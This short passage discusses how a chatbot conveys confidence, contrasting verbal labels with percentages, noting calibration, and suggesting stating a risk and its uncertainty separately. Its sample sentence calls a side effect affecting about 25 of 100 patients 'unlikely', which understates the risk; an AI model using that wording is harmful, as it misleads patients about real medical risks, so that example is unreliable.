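Stating confidence with both a word and a percentage helps only if the chatbot's percentages have been accurate in the past. "I'm fairly sure (85%)" looks more precise than "I'm fairly sure", but if only half of such answers are right, the percentage makes the overconfidence worse. OpenAI's earlier Model Spec preferred ordinary words, which is sensible when nobody has measured how often the model is right, although words can be just as badly calibrated.

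An assistant can also state the risk and its confidence in that figure in separate sentences: "This side effect is unlikely, affecting about 25 of 100 patients. I'm not sure of that number because it comes from one small trial, so I'd check the leaflet." Readers are then less likely to mistake one for the other, and they know which figure to look up.
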